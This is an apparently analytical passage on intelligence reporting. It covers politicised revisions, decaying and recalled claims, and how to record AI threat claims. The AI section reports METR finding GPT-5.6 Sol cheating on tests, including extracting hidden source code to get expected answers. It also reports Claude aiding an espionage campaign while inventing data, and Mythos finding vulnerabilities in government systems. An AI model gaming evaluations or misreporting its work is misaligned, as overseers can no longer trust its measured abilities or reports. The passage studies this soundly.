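The National Intelligence Council had judged in February that it probably wasn't. After the New York Times reported this, Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment. According to a timeline in CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Kent gave him until the end of the week and asked for "basic common sense". On 3 April, Kent wrote to intelligence officials that "we need to do some rewriting" so that the document "is not used against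 the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard and the president), Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in the New York Times.

The second memo, dated 7 April, kept the original judgment. In *Venezuela* (2025), the council also judged it "highly unlikely" that the gang coordinated large volumes of migrant smuggling, because its cells were small and decentralised. The FBI recorded a partial dissent. It agreed with the overall assessment but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies abroad. The FBI based this view partly on interviews with detained migrants, which most of the other agencies discounted because the migrants had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear.

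In May Gabbard dismissed the council's top two officials. Representative Joaquin Castro, a Democrat, said in a statement published by his office that she had fired them "for telling the truth". According to Emily Harding's article for CSIS, ODNI accused the two of politicising intelligence themselves and called the New York Times' account of the emails "false and fabricated". Harding finds the accusation against the officials "extremely difficult to believe", but she also offers an innocent explanation for Kent's request, that new interviews with migrants had become available since February.

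New interviews would be a good reason to reopen the question, but Kent's reported reason on 3 April was what opponents might do with the document, which has nothing to do with its accuracy. If that email is genuine, he was asking for more than a fresh look. The second memo should then carry at least as much weight as the first, because it repeated an unwelcome conclusion despite pressure to change it.

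Recording dissent helps readers who see both views, but the case also showed that an official who wants a particular answer can quote the dissenting agency and leave out the rest. In litigation over the deportations, the government relied heavily on an FBI assessment of the gang without submitting the council's memo, according to a motion by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation representing the migrants.

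### The withdrawn reports of 2026

On 20 February 2026 the CIA announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 products from the past decade retracted or substantially revised. It withdrew 17 and revised two, according to The Independent's *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*. The CIA published redacted versions of three, on women who recruit for white extremist groups (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020, in Trump's first term).

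The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked the 19 reports after reviewing about 300 products, a figure from PJ Media, a conservative outlet. Trump appoints the board, and its members include political supporters such as the former congressman Devin Nunes, according to International Business Times UK. The CIA's deputy director then led an internal review, which agreed with the board. According to PJ Media, an unnamed CIA official said career officers had also examined the reports.

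The CIA argued that the products were politically slanted and covered unsuitable topics, and that some relied on biased sources. The official named Planned Parenthood, an American provider of contraception and abortion, as a source for the 2020 report. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence".

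Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that such judgments belonged to intelligence professionals, not to political appointees. A former senior reviewer of the President's Daily Brief read the three published reports and wrote in The Contrarian that they made clear judgments, cited evidence and gave no policy advice. Stabile, an American University researcher writing in Lawfare, defended the analysis in the report on extremist women and attributed the report's withdrawal to politics.

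The complaint about relying on Planned Parenthood is fair if the analysts did not explain its interest in the subject, but the usual remedy would be to add a source descriptor and a second source, not to retract the report. The complaint about topics is even weaker. A dull report on contraceptives may waste a president's time without misleading him, and analysts often write on a subject because an earlier administration asked about it.

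### Telling a correction from a purge

An outsider judging whether a report was changed to correct it or because of pressure can start with the reason given. Someone correcting a report can usually point to a particular sentence and explain what is wrong with its evidence. The outsider can also ask whether the change suited the people who made it. SIS embarrassed itself and the government it served when it withdrew the "new source on trial", so its stated reason is easy to believe.

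| Action | Reason given | Who decided | Did it suit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS withdraws the new source's reports, 2003 | The chain of sources was discredited | SIS | No |
| CIA criticises the Russia assessment, 2025 | Steele's material, haste, involvement of agency heads | The CIA under Ratcliffe | Partly, since it faulted his predecessors but left the main finding in place |
| Kent asks for a new Venezuela memo, 2025 | "Common sense", then possible use against the president | Gabbard's office | It would have, but the judgment did not change |
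| CIA withdraws or revises 19 products, 2026 | Slant, topics, biased sources | The president's board and the CIA's leaders | Apparently, judging by the three published |

A correction may be right even if it benefits the people who make it. The CIA's criticism of how the agencies used Steele's material helped Trump politically, but it was specific enough that anyone with access to the secret text could check it.

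The pattern of selection across the 19 products would be more informative than any single report. Suppose that flawed reports are equally likely to annoy either party. Three chosen at random would all annoy the present administration one time in eight, which gives little reason for suspicion. The chance that all 19 would do so is about one in 500,000. Flawed reports may not be evenly split, and the CIA chose which three to publish. But it could settle much of the argument by releasing the titles of all 19, the fault it found in each, and a list of the roughly 280 that the board left alone.

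What happens to the people involved is also evidence. An agency can retrain an analyst who writes a poor source descriptor, but dismissing or disgracing analysts for their conclusions teaches the others which conclusions are safe. This is Curlee's main complaint about the period since 2025. According to Al Jazeera, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after an early report that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had declared the sites destroyed. The order of events doesn't prove why the agency's head lost his job, but an analyst there could still infer that a similar finding in the next damage report would be risky.

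A more reliable test would need access to the secret files. Reviewers chosen by both parties could read the 19 products mixed in with others from the same years, without knowing which the board had rejected, and mark any that broke Directive 203. If they marked mostly those 19, the CIA's explanation would look much stronger. The Senate's intelligence committee could arrange this, although its chairman and vice-chairman have already taken opposite sides.

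## Dating, updating and withdrawing claims

An honest analyst with a reliable source can still mislead a minister if the facts have changed since the source observed them. Suppose a dockworker saw a militant group's blue drums in a warehouse in March, and the group moved them in April. His account may be true, but a raid in October will find the warehouse empty.

### Three dates

A threat claim has three dates that people easily confuse: when the event happened, when the source learned of it, and when the collecting service issued its report. For example, a dockworker who carried in a delivery of drums in March learned of them the day they arrived, but his report is dated June because the service took three months to issue it. A crane driver who heard about the same delivery in May must have heard about it from someone else, and the two-month gap is a reason to ask who.

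Suppose the group has a 10% chance each month of moving its stock. The chance that drums seen in the warehouse in March are still there in October is 0.9⁷ = 48%. An analyst who mistakes the June date for the date of the sighting will calculate 0.9⁴ = 66%. If the dockworker's report implies a 43% chance that the warehouse held nerve agent in March, the chance that the same agent is still there in October is 0.43 × 0.48 = 21%, but this analyst will put it at 28%.

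A late copy can also make a single sighting look like continuing activity. If an allied service rewrites the June report and sends it back in September, the file contains two reports, dated June and September, of one sighting in March. The analyst may conclude that the group kept nerve agent in the warehouse all summer.

The conclusions about Iraq's chemical weapons in the American estimate of October 2002 were based partly on old information. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, analysts took their minimum figure for the stockpile, 100 metric tons, from a 1999 estimate, which relied on discrepancies in Iraq's accounting for its earlier weapons. The main evidence for renewed production, satellite images of lorries from March 2002 onwards, was fairly recent. But two of the reports from human sources that analysts considered most significant were not direct evidence of what Iraq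 was doing in 2002. One dated from 1999, and the other came from a source with "good but historical access" who described production in 1998.

Forecasts need a starting date too. In 1997 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb. The committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, but six years had passed since the Gulf War, and the committee could not be sure whether the five to seven years had already begun. A reader who saw only "five to seven years" would have assumed that Iraq would not have the material before 2002, although by the committee's reasoning Iraq might already have been close to producing it.

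ODNI's Directive 203 lists "age and continued currency of information" among the factors that a source descriptor can include. Currency depends on both the information's age and how quickly the facts change. A seven-month-old sighting of a warehouse wall is probably still current, but one of drums may not be. The directive also tells analysts to note currency where it makes a judgment uncertain, but it does not require them to give all three dates or set a date for rechecking the claim.

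In recurring reports, such as daily crisis reports, analysts do not have to confirm that an unchanged judgment still holds. By the tenth day, a minister reading a judgment about a nerve agent can't tell whether analysts have rechecked it or simply left it in place. Printing the date of the last check beside each judgment would solve this with little effort.

### Two ways to make a claim expire

The simpler way is to give each claim a fixed period of validity, such as "valid until 30 April unless renewed". Everybody understands it, and reviewers can easily find expired claims. Its weakness is the abrupt cutoff, because a claim that deserved full weight on 30 April is not worthless on 1 May.

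The period should depend on how quickly something could make the claim false. "The drums are in the warehouse" might get a month and "The group has a chemist who can make nerve agent" several years, even if both claims came from the same conversation. The analyst can also name an event that ends the period early, such as a lorry leaving the warehouse at night. Directive 203 already calls for signs of this kind, which would change a judgment if detected.

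The other way is to give the claim a score that falls with time. Network security teams especially need this, because an internet address that intruders used on Monday may belong to an innocent customer by the following week. Many teams exchange such addresses through MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes one MISP community whose 1,646 users from 845 organisations had shared more than a million items, too many to recheck by hand.

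Each item starts with a base score from 0 to 100, which combines the labels users attach to it, which can include Admiralty grades, and the reader's trust in the organisation that published it. Suppose a community gives the labels 80% of the weight and the publisher 20%. If an item from a fully trusted publisher is labelled "usually confident", which counts as 75, it scores 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100 = 80. The model ignores the label "confidence cannot be evaluated" instead of counting it as zero, so that it doesn't treat an unknown source as a bad one.

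The score then falls according to this formula:

score = base × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since anyone last saw the item in use, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ sets the shape of the decline. For an item with a base score of 80 and a lifetime τ of 120 days, t / τ is 0.25 after 30 days. With δ = 1 the score is then 80 × (1 − 0.25) = 60. With δ = 2 the exponent is ½, so the score is 80 × (1 − √0.25) = 40.

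| Days since last sighting | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 75 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| 90 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Iklody and colleagues considered two simpler formulas. In the first, the score loses the same number of points each day, so the daily loss fixes the end date and users can't choose the two separately. In the second, the score declines exponentially, so it always falls fastest at the beginning, which is wrong for some addresses. Attackers often keep using an address for the first few hours after someone spots it, then abandon it as more organisations block it, and eventually the internet provider may give it to someone else. For these addresses, setting δ below 1 makes the score fall slowly at first and faster later.

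One published example of the decay formula gives the wrong value for δ. The example is meant to halve the score of an address with a one-week lifetime after 48 hours, and it sets δ to 0.55. With that value, about 90% of the score remains after 48 hours, and the score takes nearly five days to halve. The correct δ is about 1.8. The 0.55 seems to be the exponent, 1/δ, given by mistake as δ. A security team that copied the published value would block addresses for longer than it intended.

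Each new sighting resets the score to its base value. This makes sense if a sensor has seen the address attack someone again. But if a company forwards an old record and software logs it as a new sighting, repeated reports can keep the claim from ever expiring. A claim's age should therefore be measured from the latest event, not the latest report of it.

The score is not a probability. Iklody and colleagues presented the model as work in progress and did not test whether addresses with low scores had become harmless. A team that blocks addresses wants to drop stale ones quickly, while a researcher studying an attacker's behavior wants to keep them all, including the false alarms. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) therefore discusses several uses of the model.

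It is reasonable to stop blocking an address when its score reaches zero, but a score of zero would be a poor guide to whether a warehouse holds nerve agent. When the dockworker's report expires, the analyst should return to the probability he would have given without it, which was 20% in the earlier example. An expired claim may still be true, so the minister should hear that nobody has checked it recently, not that the danger has passed.

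### How a recall works

Some claims do not go out of date because they were never any good. Suppose the dockworker admits in November that he invented his story. By then the analyst has combined it with a record showing that the group bought an ingredient of nerve agent, and other people have used his assessment:

```
officer's report ──────────┐
       │                   │
       ▼                   ▼
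  ally's copy ───────► assessment ──┬──► port security paper
                           ▲        │
purchase record ───────────┘        └──► minister's briefing ──► speech
```

Withdrawing the story takes five steps:

1. The collecting service notifies everyone who received the officer's report, including the ally, and attaches the notice to the report itself.
2. Analysts find every document that depends on it by following the arrows forwards. The port security paper cites only the assessment, so a search for the officer's report number would miss it.
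3. They remove the claim and all its copies.
4. They work out the judgment again from the evidence that is left.
5. They reissue each affected document and explain what has changed. The minister corrects her speech.

If the analyst started from 20% (odds of 0.25) and gave the dockworker's report a likelihood ratio of 3 and the purchase record a ratio of 4, his odds with both pieces of evidence were 0.25 × 3 × 4 = 3, or 75%. Without the dockworker's report, they are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 50%. The judgment drops from "likely" to "roughly even chance" on the American scale.

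If he removes the officer's report but misses the ally's copy, he may now mistake the copy for a separate source and give it the same ratio of 3. The odds are then still 0.25 × 3 × 4, and the judgment stays at 75% even though the only witness has confessed to lying.

### A fabricator in the October estimate

American intelligence only partly completed the first of these steps in 2002. According to the WMD Commission, representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, brought a source to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that had passed on Curveball's reports. Defense HUMINT first questioned him in February 2002. In his only report, he said that Iraq had decided in 1996, about six years earlier, to build mobile laboratories for biological agents to evade inspectors.

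Shortly afterwards, the CIA's operations directorate and a foreign service both judged him a fabricator. According to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*, he passed a polygraph, but the DIA warned other agencies about him. Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice in May, and senior policymakers learned that he was unreliable.

But Defense HUMINT didn't recall his report. Analysts began using it again in July, and it went into the October estimate. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) quotes a Senate Intelligence Committee report which found that five CIA assessments also cited him, and that analysts treated his story as corroboration of other reporting on mobile weapons plants. Most of that other reporting came from Curveball, who was also a fabricator.

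The notice was a separate document, and nobody had attached it electronically to the original report. An analyst who opened the report in July had to remember that a notice existed and realise that it concerned this source, whose identity was not always obvious from the text. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later said in a speech that analysts had "missed a notice". That is true, but it puts too much blame on the analysts. If 40 analysts receive a notice and each has an independent 90% chance of reading it and remembering it when needed, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

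Officials had another chance to catch the mistake while preparing Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended meetings on the draft on 2 and 3 February 2003 but did not object. He later said he hadn't known that the information came from this source. Powell used the information on 5 February, almost nine months after the notice.

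The CIA concluded after the war that sources linked to the exile group had a "negligible" effect on its overall assessments. This is plausible, since Curveball had supplied nearly all the detail about the mobile plants. But Powell might have looked harder at the claim about the plants if he had known that a supporting witness was a fabricator.

By the time the commission reported in 2005, Defense HUMINT had begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with a fabrication notice attached, and the CIA was working on a system to link reports, notices and recalls across all the agencies. The agencies still had no electronic record of which finished assessments and briefings had used which sources. The endnotes that Directive 206 has required since 2007 supply part of that record. Analysts can search them to find assessments that cite a withdrawn report, but the search won't find a minister's speech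 that relied on it.

### Why withdrawals come late

Curveball's reports were not recalled until May 2004, months after investigators had stopped believing him. In May 2003, the CIA cited two trailers found in Iraq as probable mobile weapons plants, and Curveball said that photographs of them showed familiar components. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts working in Iraq had reported that Curveball's story was "all false".

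The CIA's inspector general gave three reasons for the delay. Managers wanted the search in Iraq to finish first, they hoped to question Curveball themselves, and their analysts disagreed with one another. Some analysts also said that managers worried about how withdrawing the reports would look to the agency's leaders. It was reasonable to want to question him first, because withdrawing a true report is also a mistake. But the CIA could have marked his reports "under review, not for use in new assessments" in October and made its final decision after the interview.

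Defense HUMINT handled another source even less well. The source, an asylum seeker, reported in June 2001 that Iraq had mobile biological plants, then flatly contradicted himself in October 2003. Defense HUMINT sent out a report of his retraction but had still not recalled or corrected the original when the commission wrote its study.

The British withdrawal also came after the invasion. According to the Iraq Inquiry, SIS issued the reports from its "new source on trial" on 11 and 23 September 2002. The second report came a day before the government published its weapons dossier. SIS withdrew the source's intelligence in July 2003.

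A recall sent only to the people who had received those reports would have missed Brian Jones's analysts and the public. The analysts had not seen the reports, but their managers had overruled their objections because of them, and the public knew only the dossier. A service that withdraws such a report also needs to find out whose doubts were set aside because of it, and the government has to correct anything it published based on it.

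The CIA was more thorough with the forged uranium contract from Niger. After withdrawing its reports, it also reassessed the judgment they had supported. On 18 and 19 June 2003, an intelligence official told the Senate and House intelligence committees that the CIA had concluded too little other evidence remained to support it. This came too late to influence the decision to invade Iraq, but Congress learned how the judgment had changed as well as which reports were false.

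### The Illinois water pump

A department can publicly denounce a claim and still have copies of it in circulation. Fusion centres in the United States are state-run offices where police and other agencies pool information and share it with the federal government. On 10 November 2011, the Illinois centre distributed a report called "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", according to Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*. The report claimed that hackers from Russia had broken into a water district's control system and sabotaged a pump. Someone leaked it to reporters, who wrote dozens of sensational stories.

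There had been no attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publicly denounced the report and blamed the fusion centre, but its own Office of Intelligence and Analysis had sent the same false information to Congress and the intelligence agencies, according to Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*, which cites a Senate investigation. RFE/RL reports that the office and the fusion centre kept spreading the story after the FBI had found it baseless.

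DHS told the Senate investigators that the report had served its purpose, which was to "generate interest". It also argued that the office does not make "analytical judgments" about the quality of its information, according to the ACLU's post of the same title. Defense HUMINT had similarly called itself a "conduit" for Curveball. Even an office that only passes on information knows where it sent a report and can send a correction to the same recipients.

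The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in its 2012 report on fusion centres. The subcommittee examined 610 of the centres' reports. Nearly a third were never issued for use within DHS or elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to Security Magazine's *Senate report investigates costly DHS fusion centers*. The figure suggests that much of what the centres wrote was of little use, and perhaps that reviewers in Washington stopped some of the worst of it.

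DHS called the subcommittee's report outdated, inaccurate and too narrow, because it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. Dansky (2012) notes that the subcommittee's parent committee also denounced the report and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". Both may be right about the centres' wider value, but neither objection explains why DHS kept circulating a claim it had publicly called false.

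### What updating costs

If analysts reissued an assessment after every small change in the evidence, they would have little time for new work, and the minister would stop reading the new versions. A practical rule would be to reissue when the judgment moves to a different term on the likelihood scale, or when a source disclosed to the reader turns out to be false. Analysts could log smaller changes and include them in the next regular edition. In the dockworker's case, a fall from 75% to 50% would justify a new assessment, but a fall to 72% would not.

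People who receive fifty correction notices a day will start to ignore them, including one warning that a source fabricated information. Attaching each notice to the report it concerns helps, because analysts then see it when they open the report. The service can save urgent messages for readers who have already used the claim in an assessment or decision.

Expiry dates can also remove good evidence. A file that experts have confirmed as malicious software will still be malicious in ten years, and Iklody and colleagues accept that its score should not decay. They still suggest dropping such files after about two months in some cases, because some detection systems cannot handle millions of entries. That is a sensible use of limited storage, but a later reader should not conclude that a dropped file is safe.

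When a claim reaches its expiry date, someone should check it again before deciding whether to discard it. Before the Iraq war, most American agencies thought Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. One of the best pieces of evidence about the tubes was then six years old. In 1996 Iraq had declared conventional rockets to inspectors, and the tubes in those rockets had exactly the same dimensions and material. Analysts effectively set this aside, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the purchase. A rule that deleted every claim after five years would have removed the declaration from the file just before analysts needed it.

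## What a record of an AI threat claim must contain

Directive 206 requires endnotes that let a reader find the source document. An AI model's test score also depends on how the testers set up the test, and those details aren't included in the document's title and date, so the record of a score needs extra fields to describe that setup. Reports of misuse and accounts by officials or employees need different fields, because nobody can repeat a real attack or a private conversation under the same conditions.

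### Capability evaluations

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tasks. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%. The answer depended on how METR (2026) scored the runs in which the model had cheated:

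| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

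Suppose a model attempts a day-long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 70% (7/10) if it counts as success, and 50% (3/6) if the testers discard the runs with cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the same ten runs could put the model's horizon below, above or at exactly one day.

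METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A figure of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the longest task.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual rule may understate the model's skill, because a model that stole an answer might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting theft as success probably overstates its skill at ordinary programming, because ordinary programming rarely has a hidden answer to steal. But getting around restrictions is part of what makes a model dangerous as a hacker, and a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so.

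METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. A record of that conclusion should cite those scores as well as the time horizon.

A record of an evaluation needs at least eight fields:

| Field | Why it changes the result |
|---|---|
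| Model version | Developers may update a model without changing its name, and the new version may score differently. |
| Safeguards on or off | A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it. |
| Tools and budget | A model may finish a task with a debugger and a day of computing that it would fail without them. |
| Task set | Success on short puzzles may not carry over to a real network, and the model may have seen published tasks in training. |
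| Number of runs | A few runs leave a wide range of possible success rates. |
| Scoring rule | Testers must decide what to do about cheating and partly finished tasks. |
| Human baseline | A score of 70% is alarming if experts get 50%, and less so if students get 90%. |
| Who ran it | Testers may depend on the developer for access or need its permission to publish. |

The number of runs greatly affects the precision of one widely cited result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated network, and the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. This result establishes that the model can succeed under those conditions, but not how often. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 60%. Thirty successes in 100 runs would have given the same estimate but narrowed the interval to about 22% to 40%.

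An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

An attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt has an 11% chance of success, 83% if each has a 30% chance, and 99% if each has a 60% chance. A reader who takes "succeeded in 30% of runs" as the chance of a successful attack will therefore underestimate an attacker who keeps trying. On a defended network, however, the first failure might alert the owners and end the attack, so the record should also state whether anyone was defending the simulated network.

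A short record for the GPT-5.6 Sol result could read:

> GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours on software tasks (95% interval 5 to 40 hours), counting cheating as failure. If cheating counts as success, the figure exceeds 270 hours. METR tested the final version and a "railfree" version, both provided by OpenAI. It used the Time Horizon 1.1 suite of more than 100 tasks and its own ReAct harness, software that lets the model act and see the results. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. Confidence in this claim is low.

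"Railfree" presumably means OpenAI had removed some safeguards, and a complete record would state which version produced the score. It would also include the prompts, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Published reporting standards

AI developers publish test results in model reports, also called system cards. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological tests. They argued that many reports gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, including the test's relevance to a real threat and the interpretation of its results. It also gives examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess a report.

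STREAM is more detailed than the eight fields above, and it also covers what a test score implies about a threat, which they omit. A model may answer most questions about growing bacteria correctly without being able to help anybody make a weapon. But the first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, so it does not cover METR's software tasks or AISI's simulated network. STREAM anticipates revisions as testing methods improve.

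A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate STREAM, so any gaps are evidence of what developers chose to report without a common standard, not of unwillingness to follow one.

In June 2026, Anthropic and the White House were discussing a different kind of standard for "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, it would score how far a jailbreak went, which capabilities it exposed, and whether it had real operational effects. Separate scores would be useful because a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard may still expose only what a search engine would find.

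### Reports of misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

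Security researchers objected that Anthropic's report gave other defenders too little information to verify its claims. It contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for on their own networks. Readers also could not test the attribution to China, because Anthropic published little evidence for it. The figure of "80 to 90 percent" for Claude's share of the work could refer to commands, hours or decisions. For example, an attacker who types one command to choose a target and leaves a hundred routine commands to Claude has delegated 99% of the commands but still made the most important decision.

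Anthropic's report answers part of the criticism. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account. It also said the attackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, whose fingerprints would have helped defenders less than those of custom software. Anthropic admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that did not work. A company exaggerating its model's power would have had little reason to include this. But none of this explains the lack of evidence for the attribution, and the campaign's internet addresses might still have helped defenders.

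Anthropic first wrote in its announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anyone who had copied the first version was overstating the speed by a factor of hundreds.

A second case depended on where the evidence came from. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, a type of program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used a language model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and thought it was probably a proof of concept. Researchers at New York University then said they had written it for a study and uploaded it during testing.

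ESET had described PromptLock correctly and had been suitably cautious about its use. But a reader who heard only "first AI-powered ransomware found" could easily have assumed that criminals were attacking people with it, when it was evidence only that somebody could build such a program.

A misuse report should therefore record:

- where the reporter observed the activity, such as a victim's network, the developer's own logs or a public website;
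- when the activity happened, when the reporter found it and when the report came out;
- what the AI did and what people did, with the unit of any percentage;
- how many targets there were and how many attacks succeeded;
- the evidence for naming a culprit, and the confidence in it;
- traces that other defenders can look for, or the reason for withholding them;
- who else has examined the logs.

### "Almost all of our classified systems"

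On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told a hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was passing on a remark by General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release.

The Economist quoted him a few days later, in an article about the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, the quotation was accurate, but social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach".

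| Step | Wording | What disappeared or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rudd to Warner, in private | Not public | The public can't know what conditions Rudd attached. |
| Warner at the hearing, 11 June | "Almost all of our classified systems" | He did not specify the model version, the systems or the conditions of the test. |
| The Economist, 14 June | Warner's words | The article added no caveats. |
| Social media, 20–21 June | "NSA confirms a breach" | Warner disappeared, and a second-hand remark became an official statement. |
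| Unnamed official, 23 June | Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours | The official did not claim that Mythos had exploited them. |

News sites introduced further changes. Mishra's (2026) headline, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped the word "almost". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* described the systems as belonging to the NSA, although Warner's "our" could also have meant the military's or the whole government's. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* placed the remark at an intelligence committee hearing, which made an aside sound like intelligence testimony. Warner made it at a Banking Committee hearing that covered subjects including chip exports to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren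 Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, posted a clarification on 21 June. He thought it would be "a mistake to read that literally" and that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats. His clarification makes the literal reading less likely, but "surely" suggests he was inferring the conditions rather than reporting them. An editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, told Straight Arrow News that such corrections may never reach the people who believed the original claim.

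Two days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a weaker version. KIRO 7's copy of the story, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that the official confirmed Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the model. Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

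Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeated the Associated Press account, so the two reports have only one source between them, an unnamed official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, but that is hardly evidence either way, since the NSA would probably refuse to discuss weaknesses in classified systems whether or not Mythos had found any.

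The claim therefore has at most two origins, Rudd and the unnamed official, and both may have relied on the same test report. Their accounts support the existence of a test in which Mythos quickly found weaknesses. For the claim that it "broke into almost all" of the systems, the public has only Warner's account of what Rudd told him. Several other points remain unconfirmed:

- **The systems.** "Almost all" could mean nine out of ten or several hundred, and nobody has named them.
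- **The setting.** Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* claims that the NSA used replicas of its networks. This is plausible, but the article gives no source for it.
- **The model version.** The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, according to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*. But parts of the agency had access to the later Mythos 5 until June, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported. The test could have used either.
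- **The help it had.** Testers may have given Mythos other tools, passwords or a starting point inside the network.
- **The comparison.** More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Without results for other models or human testers on the same systems, nobody can tell how much Mythos added.

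An honest record of the claim would be much less dramatic than the headlines:

> Anthropic's Mythos (version unknown) found vulnerabilities in some highly sensitive US government systems within hours during an authorised test. The sources are an unnamed US official (23 June 2026) and Senator Warner (11 June 2026), who was passing on a private remark by General Rudd. The two may share an origin. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing. Rudd heads the NSA, but we do not know whether he saw the results himself or heard a summary. The claim that Mythos broke into any system, or into "almost all" of them, is unconfirmed.

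Some commentators used Warner's remark to explain the government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The CyberSec Guru points out that Anthropic's public statement about the order doesn't mention the NSA test. The omission doesn't rule out a connection, but a record should not claim one without evidence.

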